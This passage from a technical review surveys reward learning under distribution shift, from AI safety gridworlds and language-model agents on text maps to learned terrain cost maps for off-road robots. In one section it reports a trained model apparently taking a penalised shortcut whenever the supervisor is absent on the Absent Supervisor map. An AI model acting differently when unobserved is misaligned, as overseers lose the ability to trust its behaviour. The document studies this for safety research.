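The researchers trained on a single layout because training on many variants would have made the test maps familiar. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) contrasts this with work by Zhang and colleagues, whose agents generalised perfectly across similar gridworlds after training on 10,000 of them. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) call their results unsurprising because neither algorithm was designed for this problem. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a correct penalty for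 lava is not enough to keep a learned policy out of it.

### Language models reading the map as text

In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao published *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, which converts the suite to text. At each step the model receives the map as rows of characters, along with its last four observations and moves. The prompt identifies the agent's symbol and the four possible moves. It omits the objective, the rewards and the meaning of the other symbols, partly so that models would not recall safe behaviour from descriptions of the suite in their training data. The researchers ran each model for 100 episodes of at most 50 moves.

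| Model | Lava map | Rough share of lava-map runs reaching the goal | Island map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | 21% | 43.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | 22% | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | Almost none | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | 51% | 45.5 |

The highest possible score was about 40 on the lava map and about 45 on the island map (Island Navigation). The shares in the third column are rough estimates. They assume that every run scored either 40 or −55, the scores the paper gives for one successful and one failed GPT-5-mini run. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's average ranged from −22 to 12 across random seeds.

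In the failed run on the lava map, GPT-5-mini's written reasoning shows it trying to go around the lava. It moved down, travelled right and concluded that it was "directly underneath the clear gap to the right of the lava", but it was still under a lava cell when it moved up. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the error to unreliable matching of characters in the text to columns on the map. In another run, the same model waited until it had passed the last lava cell before moving up, and it reached the goal in 10 moves.

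This also helps explain why the models nearly solved the island map. Its water lies around the edges, with open ground between the start and the goal, so a model that misjudges its column by one cell usually just takes an extra step, whereas turning upwards one column too early on the lava map is fatal.

But these scores are weak evidence about moved lava, because the models had never trained on the original layout and so had no old route to repeat. The lava also may not have moved at all. Çağatan and Zhao ran four smaller models on the lava map before training them, and three averaged −52.00, −52.04 and −52.00. A run scores −52 when the model walks right from the start and enters lava on its second move. That can't happen on test map 2, where the top row is clear and the nearest lava is five moves away. If that map had come up in a random half of the runs, the three averages could not all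 have been so close to −52. The published code loads the training map unless the user asks for a test map, so all of these runs probably took place on the training map.

The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that the models struggle to read a text map than that they struggle with distribution shift. Much stronger models now exist, so the scores do not show the limit of what language models can do.

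### What reinforcement learning fixed

Çağatan and Zhao then trained the four smaller models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, an algorithm that runs a model several times from the same start and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. On the lava map, training scores rose steadily at every model size, and validation scores rose along with them. The reward penalised lava, and the models learned to avoid it. This is evidence about moved lava only if validation used the other layouts, because if it used the training layout, the result means that the models learned one route.

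On a map called Absent Supervisor, the same training used a reward that sometimes omits a penalty. A shortcut to the goal crosses a penalty tile, but the agent loses 30 points for crossing it only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the runs. The hidden performance function always subtracts the 30 points. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The 15-point difference would be expected if the model took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. More training on the visible reward would not remove that difference, since the model was already doing what earned the most visible reward.

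On the island map, the smaller models learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models treated the water as the goal, probably because entering either one ends the run. Ending a run early also loses fewer points, and GRPO compares runs only with one another, so it reinforced entering the water early over wandering. The 7-billion-parameter model had the same problem, but one 14-billion-parameter run escaped it and scored about 45.

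A further cause may be that the published code applies the 50-point penalty for water only to the hidden score. The visible reward consists of −1 per move and +50 for the goal, although Leike and colleagues describe it as the same as the hidden score on the island map. The original agents also received their distance from the nearest water as a separate number, which the text prompt does not include.

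Entering water after three moves therefore gives a visible score of −3, while wandering for all 50 moves gives −50. With the penalty included, entering water would score −53, slightly worse than wandering. The untrained models averaged between −2.1 and −7.6 on this map, which also fits runs that ended early in water with no penalty. If Çağatan and Zhao used the published rewards unchanged, the visible reward on the island map omits the hazard, like the proxy reward in Lavaland, where the designer forgot it. The map would then be a poor control, and the models' move towards water would be partly a reward failure.

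### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy trained on a correct reward can also fail without becoming erratic. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of randomly generated mazes. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the corner.

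This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills on new maps but uses them to pursue something other than what its training reward specified. The reward was correct, but reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had earned the same score on every training map, and the agent learned to go to the corner.

In another maze, the agent earned its training reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding runs in which the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether this counts as a failure depends on which the designer wanted.

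*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a rerun with simplified five-by-five mazes, notes that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Reaching an object therefore doesn't by itself show skill, so tests of an agent's preference also have to measure its competence.

Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing how well two explanations predict a path. One is a mixture of agents that each try to reach some cell, and the other is a mixture of arbitrary policies with no goal. On a small grid, they gave both explanations equal prior probability, then computed the probability, given the path, that the agent was goal-directed.

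| Behaviour after the change | Probability of a goal-directed agent |
|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 0.9999 |
| Repeats a memorised path, then moves at random | 0.0674 |

By this standard, the 2017 agents that bumped into walls had lost their skill rather than pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralisation only when training is varied enough to teach robust skills. A single lava layout did not provide that variety. Training on thousands of mazes taught agents to navigate well, but it left the goal ambiguous because the cheese was always in the same corner.

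The remedy is to include maps that separate the two goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many such maps an agent needs. In their version, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and they varied the share of training mazes in which it is somewhere else. Agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes went to the corner until that share reached about 10%.

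Suppose every maze is worth at most 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of them. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average, and ordinary training may stop before correcting so small a loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead had a second program choose the training mazes on which the agent's regret was highest. A corner-seeking agent has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so those mazes came up more often. Agents trained this way learned to seek the cheese when only 1% of the underlying mazes separated the goals. The method was less reliable when such mazes were even rarer, and on a harder task with keys and chests, poor estimates of regret sometimes made it worse than ordinary training.

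The required share also depends on the game. In the side-scrolling game CoinRun, the agent learned to run to the right end of the level instead of collecting a coin. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by placing the coin at a random location in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

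All of these remedies assume that the reward is correct on the additional maps, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If the reward model gives lava a value of zero, training on more maps with lava will teach the agent to cross it more efficiently.

### Telling a bad reward from a bad policy

A path through lava looks the same whether a faulty reward or a misgeneralising policy caused it. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well on that reward, whereas a misgeneralising agent scores poorly on the reward that trained it. An experimenter can therefore score each test run with both the learned reward and the true reward.

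On a small map, it's possible to go further and divide the regret between the two causes. Let r be the true reward, ξ\* the best path under it, ξ̂ the best path under the learned reward, and ξ the path the agent took. Then

regret = [r(ξ\*) − r(ξ̂)] + [r(ξ̂) − r(ξ)].

The first bracket is the loss from planning perfectly with the learned reward. The second is the additional loss from what the agent did. On the fifteen-cell map with lava in place of grass, the straight route has a true reward of −94 and the detour has a true reward of 4.

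| Agent | Path taken | Loss from reward | Loss from policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward omits lava, policy follows it | Straight | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Reward penalises lava, policy ignores the change | Straight | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| Reward omits lava, policy repeats an old detour | Detour | 98 | −98 | 0 |

The first two agents have the same hazard rate and regret, but only the first needs a better reward model. The third looks safe because its two errors cancel, and it could enter the lava as soon as someone retrains it on the new map.

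The calculation requires the best path under the learned reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the best score in each of their mazes with a graph algorithm, which is practical on grids of that size. In larger worlds, an experimenter can freeze the learned reward and train several new policies on the test map, as Baur and colleagues did. If the new policies avoid the lava and the original one does not, the original policy is at fault. If they all enter it and score highly on the learned reward, the reward is at fault. If they enter it and score poorly, their training failed and the result is weak evidence about the reward.

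The CoinRun agent had one network that chose moves and another that estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. The second network gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent passed through and kept going right in all 114 runs where it reached the wall. The two networks had learned different wrong goals, so inspecting the value estimates could mislead someone trying to predict where the agent would go.

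Misreading the map needs a separate check, because the division above can count it as either a policy loss or a reward loss. If GPT-5-mini misjudges its position, the loss appears under policy. If a reward model values lava correctly but mistakes a lava cell for dirt in a camera image, the loss appears under reward. The experimenter can repeat the run with exact coordinates and terrain labels in place of the text or image. If the agent then avoids the lava, the original failure was a perception error.

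## Neural reward models under changed movement, layouts and objects

Lavaland's reward functions have a separate weight for lava, so it is easy to see that training did not affect that weight. A neural network has no such weight to inspect, and it returns a number for any cell, image or arrangement of objects, including ones unlike anything in its training data. Several recent studies learn a reward, freeze it and reuse it in a changed world. Most of them change how the robot moves, where it starts or which objects are present, but not where the hazards are.

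### One posterior from four kinds of feedback

Baur and colleagues treat comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops as evidence about the same hidden reward R. They assume that the pieces of feedback are independent once R is given, so the posterior is a product:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · P(comparisons | R) · P(demonstrations | R) · P(ratings | R) · P(stops | R).

Each factor has its own model of the person.

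- For a comparison, the person chooses between two paths according to the exponential formula used throughout this field, with β for reliability.
- For a demonstration, the same formula applies at every step. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is the total reward still available after that action if the robot does its best from then on.
- For a rating, the person sorts paths into bands by total reward, with some noise. The bands can have different widths.
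- For a stop, mistakes accumulate. If Δₜ is the reward that the move at step t gives up relative to the best move, the chance of a stop at step τ is 1 − exp(−λ Σₜ ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ). A larger λ means a stricter person, and a smaller ρ means that old mistakes fade faster.

On the fifteen-cell map, the robot gives up 1 point by stepping onto the grass and 98 by stepping onto lava in the same place. With λ = 0.05, the person stops the robot about 5% of the time on grass and 99% on lava.

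If a person prefers the detour, the robot's probability that the grass weight is −3 rather than 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.86, the same effect as the detour proxy has in the Lavaland example. If the person then watches the robot step onto the grass and lets it continue, that probability falls only to 0.85, because the person would do so 95% of the time if the weight were −3 and always if it were 0. By contrast, letting the robot continue after it steps onto lava would be very strong evidence that the lava is harmless.

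Computing the exact posterior is intractable for a neural network, so Baur and colleagues approximate it. One network outputs a mean and variance for each state's reward, and another estimates Q. The training objective favours a good fit to all the feedback and penalises departures from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A further term keeps the rewards and Q values consistent with each other.

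The assumed noise levels determine how much a rating counts relative to a demonstration, so nobody has to set the weighting by hand. But those assumptions can be wrong. Baur and colleagues generated demonstrations from an almost random demonstrator while the model assumed a near-expert. With all four kinds of feedback, the score fell from 100 to 38.1 on a grid with a cliff, from 100 to 50.0 on one with sparse rewards, and from 95.3 to 73.0 on one with a trap. The same kind of error in the comparisons lowered the score by at most 10 points on any grid.

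### Random actions on three grids

The scores below are averages over ten runs with normal movement, on the scale from 0 for random movement to 100.

| Feedback | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59.2 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| Demonstrations | 80.4 | 95.0 | 46.5 |
| Ratings | 41.1 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| Stops | 84.1 | 90.0 | 46.1 |
| All four | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| All four, 64 items in total | 61.9 | 52.9 | 46.3 |

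These scores are returns, not hazard rates, and different behaviour can produce the same return. On the sparse grid, the return of 50.0 after faulty demonstrations has a standard error of 16.7, which is what five successes and five complete failures would produce. On the trap grid, several very different reward models score about 46 with almost no variation between runs. Their policies probably stay out of the trap but never reach the goal, in which case they would have a perfect hazard rate.

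A learned reward function that is closer overall to the true one doesn't guarantee a better policy. Baur and colleagues measured closeness with the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions directly and ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. With 64 items of feedback on the trap grid, the mixture of all four feedback types had the smallest distance of any combination, 0.478, but its policy scored 46.3. Another mixture had a distance of 0.633, and its policy scored 75.5.

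To test changed movement, Baur and colleagues froze each reward model and raised the chance of a random action from 0 to 0.8. They trained a new policy at each level. The cliff and the trap stayed in place.

Changed movement can expose a bad reward even on a familiar map. Suppose the shortest route follows a cliff edge for eight steps, the chance of a random action is 0.2, and one of the four unintended actions leads over the edge. The robot then has a 5% chance of falling at each step, or about 34% over the eight steps. A good planner moves away from the edge, into cells that a demonstrator with reliable movement had no reason to visit. A reward learned only from that demonstrator is poorly determined in those cells.

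The results fit this account. On the cliff and trap grids, policies trained on the combined reward lost performance more gradually than those trained on a single kind of feedback. A policy that imitated the demonstrations directly also lost performance quickly. Baur and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no table of scores for each noise level, and they include no curve for the sparse grid.

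All the curves must meet at a score of 0 when the noise level reaches 0.8. The grids have five actions, so at that level an agent carries out its intended action with probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and each of the other four with probability 0.8/4 = 0.2. Every policy is then uniformly random, which the scale scores as 0, so the right-hand end of the plot contains no information about the reward models. The score of 100 is set on the grid with normal movement, so even a policy trained on the true reward must fall from 100 to 0 as the noise rises. The loss due to a learned reward is therefore how far its policy scores below the true-reward policy at the same noise level.

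### Keeping only what holds everywhere

Changed movement is easier to handle if the demonstrations already include some. A person steering a robot along a cliff on dry ground reveals little about how bad a fall would be, but on ice, the distance they keep from the edge is informative. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that rewards transfer when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Its program cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable first estimate, then requests demonstrations in whichever dynamics should reduce its uncertainty most. It needs significantly fewer demonstrations, and the transfer guarantee covers any dynamics.

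Invariance methods use variation in the data differently. They search for a reward that explains every group of demonstrations and discard whatever explains only some of them. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep the demonstrations of different experts apart and add a penalty for each group e:

penalty(e) = ‖ average features in group e − average features expected under the learned reward ‖².

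In their gridworld, three groups of experts walk from the bottom left corner to the top right by different routes, and one route has far more demonstrations than the others. Ordinary inference from the pooled data overfitted to the demonstrated routes. With the penalty, the learned reward accounted for the different routes. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that such a reward would be easier to use after obstacles are added, but they did not add any.

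The transfer tests used simulated walking robots with altered body mass, joint range, motor range and friction. When body mass changed, the penalty improved performance for three of five robots over a wide range of changes and did not reduce it for the other two. These results use the penalty strengths that performed best for each robot, which may overstate the method's benefit.

Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) are more explicit in *ConTraIRL* about what has to be familiar. Their method learns one representation of the robot's dynamics and another of its goal, then recombines them. It applies to a new pairing if the dynamics appeared in training with another goal and the goal appeared with other dynamics. For example, a robot trained on fast running on normal ground and slow walking on slippery ground could then try fast running on slippery ground. The method also needs a few expert states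 from the new setting and a label for the stage of the task. It earned the highest returns on four simulated locomotion benchmarks and raised success rates in simulated assistive robotics, but none of these tasks involved an unfamiliar hazard.

### Courses whose hazards stay in place

Continuous courses look closer to navigation, since the robot can move in any direction among round hazards. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) uses one called Nav2D, a circular room with four hazardous areas. The agent starts in the centre, has 75 steps and observes only its two coordinates. A neural network learns a reward from comparisons by a simulated person who prefers paths that go far and avoid the hazards. The program adds a bonus for variety and trains a set of behaviours, called skills, that cover the room in different directions. With only 40 comparisons, the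 skills followed the person's preferences about as poorly as those of LSD, a method that uses no human feedback.

Hussonnois and colleagues then gave the agent random starting points and goals. A controller chose one skill at each step and received a reward only for reaching the goal.

| Method | Information about hazards | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaSD, their method | Comparisons | 98.5% | 6.7 |
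| LSD | None | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL with comparisons | Comparisons | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL with the true reward | True reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |

HaSD cut the cost by nearly half, while the share of goals reached fell by only one percentage point. SMERL, which optimises the human reward before it adds variety, had the lowest cost when it learned from comparisons, but its agent missed almost a third of the goals.

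The four hazards are fixed, and only the start and the goal change. The test therefore measures whether skills retain what the reward model learned about known hazards, not whether the reward transfers to new ones. The controller also does not use the reward model itself. An agent that observes only its coordinates could not detect that the hazards had moved.

Hussonnois and colleagues also use a square Hazardous-Room, in which simulated robots sense the hazards with lidar, which measures distances. A reward learned from those readings could in principle still apply if a hazard moved. But this room's four hazards are fixed in place as well, so the experiment doesn't test that.

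A learned safety constraint can depend even more heavily on one map. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, use a goal task with eight circular hazards from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard suite of simulated safety tests. They supply a rule that forbids the robot to come within a fixed radius of any of eight points, and the program learns the points' coordinates, 16 numbers in all, from paths labelled safe or unsafe. The goal moves to a new place whenever the robot reaches it, but the learned coordinates are correct only while the hazards stay in place, and the rule cannot represent a ninth hazard.

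### A language model's account of the person's intent

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) does change the objects. In its example, a robot learns from demonstrations to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The learned reward may amount to "avoid laptops", when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything water would damage.

GIFT works in three stages.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, receives descriptions of paths the person preferred and of ordinary paths through the same scenes. It writes a short account of the intent that would explain the difference.
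2. At test time, the language model receives that account and a list of the new objects. It matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or labels it a "distractor".
3. The program keeps the real positions, replaces each new object with its match, and scores the path with the frozen reward.

The new score of a path ξ′ is R(f(ξ′)), where R is the old reward and f makes the substitutions. A changed layout affects the score through the positions, and a new object does so through its match. The reward in these experiments is a weighted sum of features such as distances to objects, but the method would also work with a neural network.

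| Task | What the person wants | Gain over the next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Place Mug | Liquids kept away from water-sensitive objects | 7% |
| Sweep Spill | Paper items swept away from a spill | 7% |
| Pack Backpack | Art supplies packed, or reading material | 20% |
| Store Into Drawer | Valuables stored, or electronics | 20% |

The gains are in how often the reward correctly predicts which of two paths the person prefers. Amin and colleagues averaged this rate over 250 pairs of paths per scene and three random seeds, and used more than 50 objects. They compared GIFT with matching by appearance, by the wording of descriptions, and by the same language model without the inferred intent. In the backpack task, matching by appearance linked a paintbrush to a broomstick, and matching by wording linked it to a toothbrush. GIFT linked it to modelling clay, which someone packing for an art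 class would want.

All four tasks use a robot arm at a table, and none involves navigation. Place Mug comes closest, because the arm has to carry the mug around things it should avoid. Amin and colleagues also repeated two of the tasks with a physical arm, and the reward was again higher for suitable objects such as the clay. GIFT received the name of every object, whereas a robot on open ground would first have to identify what it saw.

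### Language and terrain

Two studies from October 2026 apply the same kind of knowledge to terrain. *OWLS* (2026) describes a rover that plans directly over the scores a vision-language model gives to each part of the camera image. Such a model relates pictures to text, so it can compare ground the rover has never driven on with a description of drivable terrain. The scores become speeds for a planner that minimises travel time. A planner of this kind treats low-scoring ground as slow rather than forbidden, so it may cross a narrow strip of very bad ground if going around would take longer.

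Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, asked a language model for 300 statements that one kind of ground is easier to cross than another, plus 7 ties. Their program turns these into 16 prototypes, each with a direction μₖ in the feature space of a vision-language model and a value tₖ between 0 and 1. A patch of ground x then scores

s(x) = Σₖ πₖ(x)·tₖ, where πₖ(x) = exp(κ μₖ·x) / Σⱼ exp(κ μⱼ·x).

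People can later adjust the prototypes by marking which of two places in an image is easier to cross.

The shares πₖ always add up to 1, however little the patch resembles any prototype. Suppose there are two prototypes, a gravel road worth 0.9 and water worth 0.1, and κ is 20. A patch with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to them gets shares of about 88% and 12% and a score of 0.80. A patch with similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same score, because the shares depend only on the difference between the similarities. The model can therefore score unfamiliar ground as confidently as familiar ground.

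The labels are also limited because they only rank regions. As Schwaiger and colleagues note, a ranking doesn't show how much easier one region is than another. Lava and mud can both rank below gravel, for example, with nothing to show that lava would destroy the robot.

### When the evidence runs out

The two-path map allows a rough comparison. If the unfamiliar cell on the four-step shortcut is lava with a true weight of −10, the robot should take the eight-step detour.

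| Source of the missing value | Value given to the cell | Short path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior with mean 0 | 0 | −4 | Short |
| Invariance, if the cell resembles dirt | 0 | −4 | Short |
| Language model, no match | 0 | −4 | Short |
| Language model, matched to grass | −3 | −7 | Short |
| Language model, matched to a hazard worth −100 | −100 | −104 | Long |

With a prior, as in MAVRL, the likely failure is indifference to the unfamiliar terrain. Penalizing uncertainty would not necessarily help. The prior's standard deviation is only 1, so subtracting two standard deviations lowers the short path to −6, which still beats −8. A neural network also may not return to its prior on unfamiliar terrain, whereas the lava weight in Lavaland provably kept its prior. The penalty for departing from the prior applies only to states in the training feedback, and the network can extrapolate to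 any mean and variance elsewhere. A large variance would be a useful warning, much like ensemble disagreement in ReQueST, but the network is not guaranteed to produce one.

An invariance penalty does not affect the lava weight if no group of experts ever met lava, because every lava count is then zero, as on Lavaland's training map. A hazard that only one group met is more worrying, because that group's detour around it would look like a personal preference, which these methods are designed to remove. ConTraIRL's reward measures how closely a state resembles the experts' states, so it would give a hazard a similar reward to safe ground if the two differed only in ways its networks have learned to ignore.

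Only the language model brings in knowledge about lava from outside the robot's training data, so it is the most promising of the three on hazards that people have written about. It can still fail when no known object is a good match. Amin and colleagues prompt the model to use the distractor label whenever it finds no strong match, and the method has no way to abstain. If the demonstrations suggested an intent of keeping the wheels dry, lava might count as irrelevant and get no penalty. A reasonable match can also fail, because the new object inherits the old one's weight. If the model matches lava to grass, the penalty is too small to justify four extra steps. The model can also be too cautious, for example if it matches harmless red clay to lava and sends the robot the long way round.

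## Real vehicles on unfamiliar ground

An off-road robot faces a version of the lava problem when it reaches ground that was not in its training data. In a laser scan, tall grass that a heavy vehicle could push through can look like a wall, and a mud hole can look like flat road. The planner requires a value for every patch of ground in range, so the robot's software has to assign one even to ground it was never trained to value.

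Most of these robots store costs, which are negative rewards, in a cost map, a grid centred on the robot. The planner looks for a path with a low total cost that ends near the goal. Nobody knows the true reward on a real hillside, so researchers can't compute regret. Instead, they count how often a person has to take over, compare the robot's path with a human's, or check whether the robot reached the goal without leaving approved ground. These measures capture over-caution only indirectly, through longer paths and missed goals.

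### A cost map from an hour of driving

*Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses about an hour of human driving to train a neural network that produces cost maps for a large all-terrain vehicle. Each map covers 80 by 80 metres in half-metre cells. The network computes each cell's cost from 12 features supplied by a laser scanner, including height, slope and roughness.

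1. The program takes 7.5 seconds of human driving and treats the last position as the goal.
2. The network assigns a cost to every cell of the map recorded at the start.
3. A planner simulates many drives with a model of the vehicle's steering and finds cheap ones that end near the goal.
4. The program compares where the planner and the person went, and corrects the costs.

The correction for a cell s is

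change in cost(s) ∝ D_planner(s) − D_human(s),

where D measures how often each of them visits the cell. Suppose a person drives the detour on the fifteen-cell map, and the network starts with equal costs everywhere. The planner goes straight across, so costs rise in the three cells between start and target and fall along the person's route. Two of those three cells are dirt, but the person also drove on dirt, so over many recordings the network should attribute the difference to grass.

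If neither the person nor the planner ever visits lava, training doesn't correct the cost the network assigns to it, but that cost can still change as the network learns about other terrain. Triest and colleagues warn that networks can make confident mistakes about terrain that people rarely visited.

The remedy is to train 16 networks and combine their costs with CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. The risk setting runs from −1 to 1. At 0.9 the program averages the highest tenth of the costs for each cell, at 0 it averages all of them, and at −0.9 it averages the lowest tenth. For example, if 14 networks give a grass cell a cost of 1 and the other two give it 9, the combined cost is 9 at a setting of 0.9, 2 at 0, and 1 at −0.9.

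| Risk setting | Cost of one grass cell | Cost of crossing four |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 (bold) | 1 | 4 |
| 0 (neutral) | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 (cautious) | 9 | 36 |

Only the cautious vehicle takes a detour with a penalty of 12. The program applies CVaR to each cell separately, so it is pessimistic in the same way as the step-by-step rule in Lavaland.

The field test near Pittsburgh used a course of about 1.6 km, with satellite-positioned waypoints 50 metres apart. A safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or passed a waypoint without coming within 4 metres of it. The baseline was a map that treated tall objects as obstacles.

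| Cost map | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Learned, bold | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Learned, neutral | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Learned, cautious | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

The learned maps did better than the baseline, but with one count per setting, the difference between 3 and 4 interventions means little. The counts also include interventions for over-caution as well as for danger. One of the baseline's interventions came when the vehicle couldn't reach a waypoint in tall grass. With the cautious map, the vehicle went around grass about 25 cm high, which it drove over with the baseline and some of the other learned maps. Triest and colleagues don't count such detours, but the vehicle drove about 6% further with the cautious map than with the neutral one.

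The test is also weak evidence about new terrain, because the training recordings already included tall grass, bushes and steep gravel slopes. The networks' outputs differed on ground that was hard to judge, and the researchers did not deliberately leave any hazard out of the data. When they used linear functions instead of networks, the risk setting barely changed the map because the functions' outputs were so similar. That similarity doesn't show that the linear functions were more reliable, since they were trained on no more driving data than the networks.

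### Ground out of sight and ground nobody drove on

A robot may also have to judge familiar terrain that it can't yet see. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) train one network to fill gaps in the map and assign costs. The correct answers for the gaps come from later in the drive, when the robot has usually had a better view of the same place. In hardware trials, filling gaps and adjusting for uncertainty together led to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving.

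The network also learns a speed limit for each cell from the speeds people drove there. People didn't drive on most cells, so the researchers also train the network on a small number of those, with a target speed of zero. This makes the network somewhat more cautious, but an undriven cell may be good ground that wasn't on anyone's route.

In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) instead treat undriven ground as unknown. Their network uses satellite images, aerial laser scans and public maps to predict how easily a robot can cross ground far beyond the range of its sensors. The training data cover 299 scenes and 1,130 km of driving recorded by satellite positioning. When training the network to predict routes, they assume that some undriven cells are drivable and correct the training error for them.

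The recordings show where someone could drive but not where driving would be dangerous, so the researchers add targets based on slope, sudden changes in height and the strength of the laser's reflection. The slope target falls from 1 on level ground to about 0.84 at 15 degrees and 0.5 at 30 degrees. Water and vegetation reflect weakly, so they get low targets. Soft bare ground that is flat and reflects well could still score highly, because none of these targets depends on how soft the ground is. The recordings also come from unknown vehicles, and a smaller robot might get stuck where a truck did not.

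The researchers tested a Warthog, a large wheeled robot, on seven routes at two sites. With the long-range map, its paths were within 5.5% of the length of a human's, compared with 13.9% for a robot that planned only from its own sensors. Operators intervened about 85% less often. The small difference in length suggests that needless detours added little distance on average, but it doesn't show how often the robot avoided harmless ground. The test was mainly about ground beyond sensor range, which isn't necessarily an unfamiliar kind of terrain.

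### EVORA: predicting traction

In *EVORA*, Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023) test a robot near vegetation unlike any in its training data. Their system predicts traction, the robot's actual speed divided by the speed its controller commanded. A value of 1 means no slip, and 0 means the robot is stuck. The robot measures traction as it drives, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

EVORA separates two sources of uncertainty. One is randomness in the terrain, since two bushes can look the same and still differ in how much they slow the robot. More data won't remove this, so the network predicts a probability for each level of traction. The other is lack of data, which the system estimates by asking how typical a patch's features are of the training set. It computes a confidence score,

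g = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min),

where p is the estimated density of training examples around the patch's features, and p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest densities found in training. A score below 0 means that the patch is less typical than anything the robot trained on. The planner adds a penalty for entering patches below a chosen threshold.

For ground that passes this check, the planner applies CVaR to traction. EVORA averages the worst fraction α of outcomes, so an α of 0.9 is only mildly cautious, whereas 0.9 on the scale used for the all-terrain vehicle is very cautious.

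Suppose a bush 6 metres deep has a traction of 1 half the time and 0.2 otherwise, and the commanded speed is 1 metre per second. The average traction is 0.6, so a planner that uses the average predicts a 10-second crossing. The crossing actually takes either 6 or 30 seconds, which averages 18. A planner with α set to 0.8 uses a traction of 0.5 and predicts 12 seconds, so it would take an 11-second detour over clear ground, while the planner that uses the average would drive into the bush.

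Cai and colleagues tested the planner on two robots.

- **A small car on an indoor track.** After 10 minutes of training data, each planner drove two laps in each of five trials and could choose between a shortcut through artificial vegetation and a clear detour. With α at 0.8, EVORA finished every trial and had the best time.
- **Spot, a four-legged robot, outdoors.** After 5 minutes of walking data, each planner made six trips through grass and bushes. EVORA did best with α at 0.9. A comparison planner with large fixed penalties for grass and bushes often found no acceptable route, because they covered most of the area, and people had to intervene.

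Another outdoor test took place in much taller vegetation than the training area had. The researchers set the threshold at 0 and ran six trials, or three round trips. When the robot avoided low-confidence ground, it needed no interventions and reached its goals faster. Otherwise, it was more likely to get stuck and needed people to steer it out.

This is good evidence that avoiding unfamiliar ground can help on a real robot. But the unfamiliar ground in the test was also bad, so the test couldn't measure how often the robot would avoid good ground just because it was unfamiliar. In a simulation built from recordings of two forests, avoiding unfamiliar ground raised the success rate by up to 30%, but stricter thresholds made the trips longer.

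The confidence score can also fail to flag new terrain. EVORA's network takes only two inputs, the height of the ground and one of 24 terrain labels from an image classifier. A flat patch of lava would get one of those labels, as it does in the hardest version of Lavaland, and might then look familiar. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the system may fail where the surroundings look too different from the training environment.

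EVORA learns how the robot moves, but its researchers write the objective, which is to arrive quickly. If the owner wanted the robot to stay off a flower bed with excellent traction, nothing in that objective would make EVORA steer around it. The trials support caution about unfamiliar ground, but they don't test whether a program can infer what a person wants.

### Preferences for terrain that looks new

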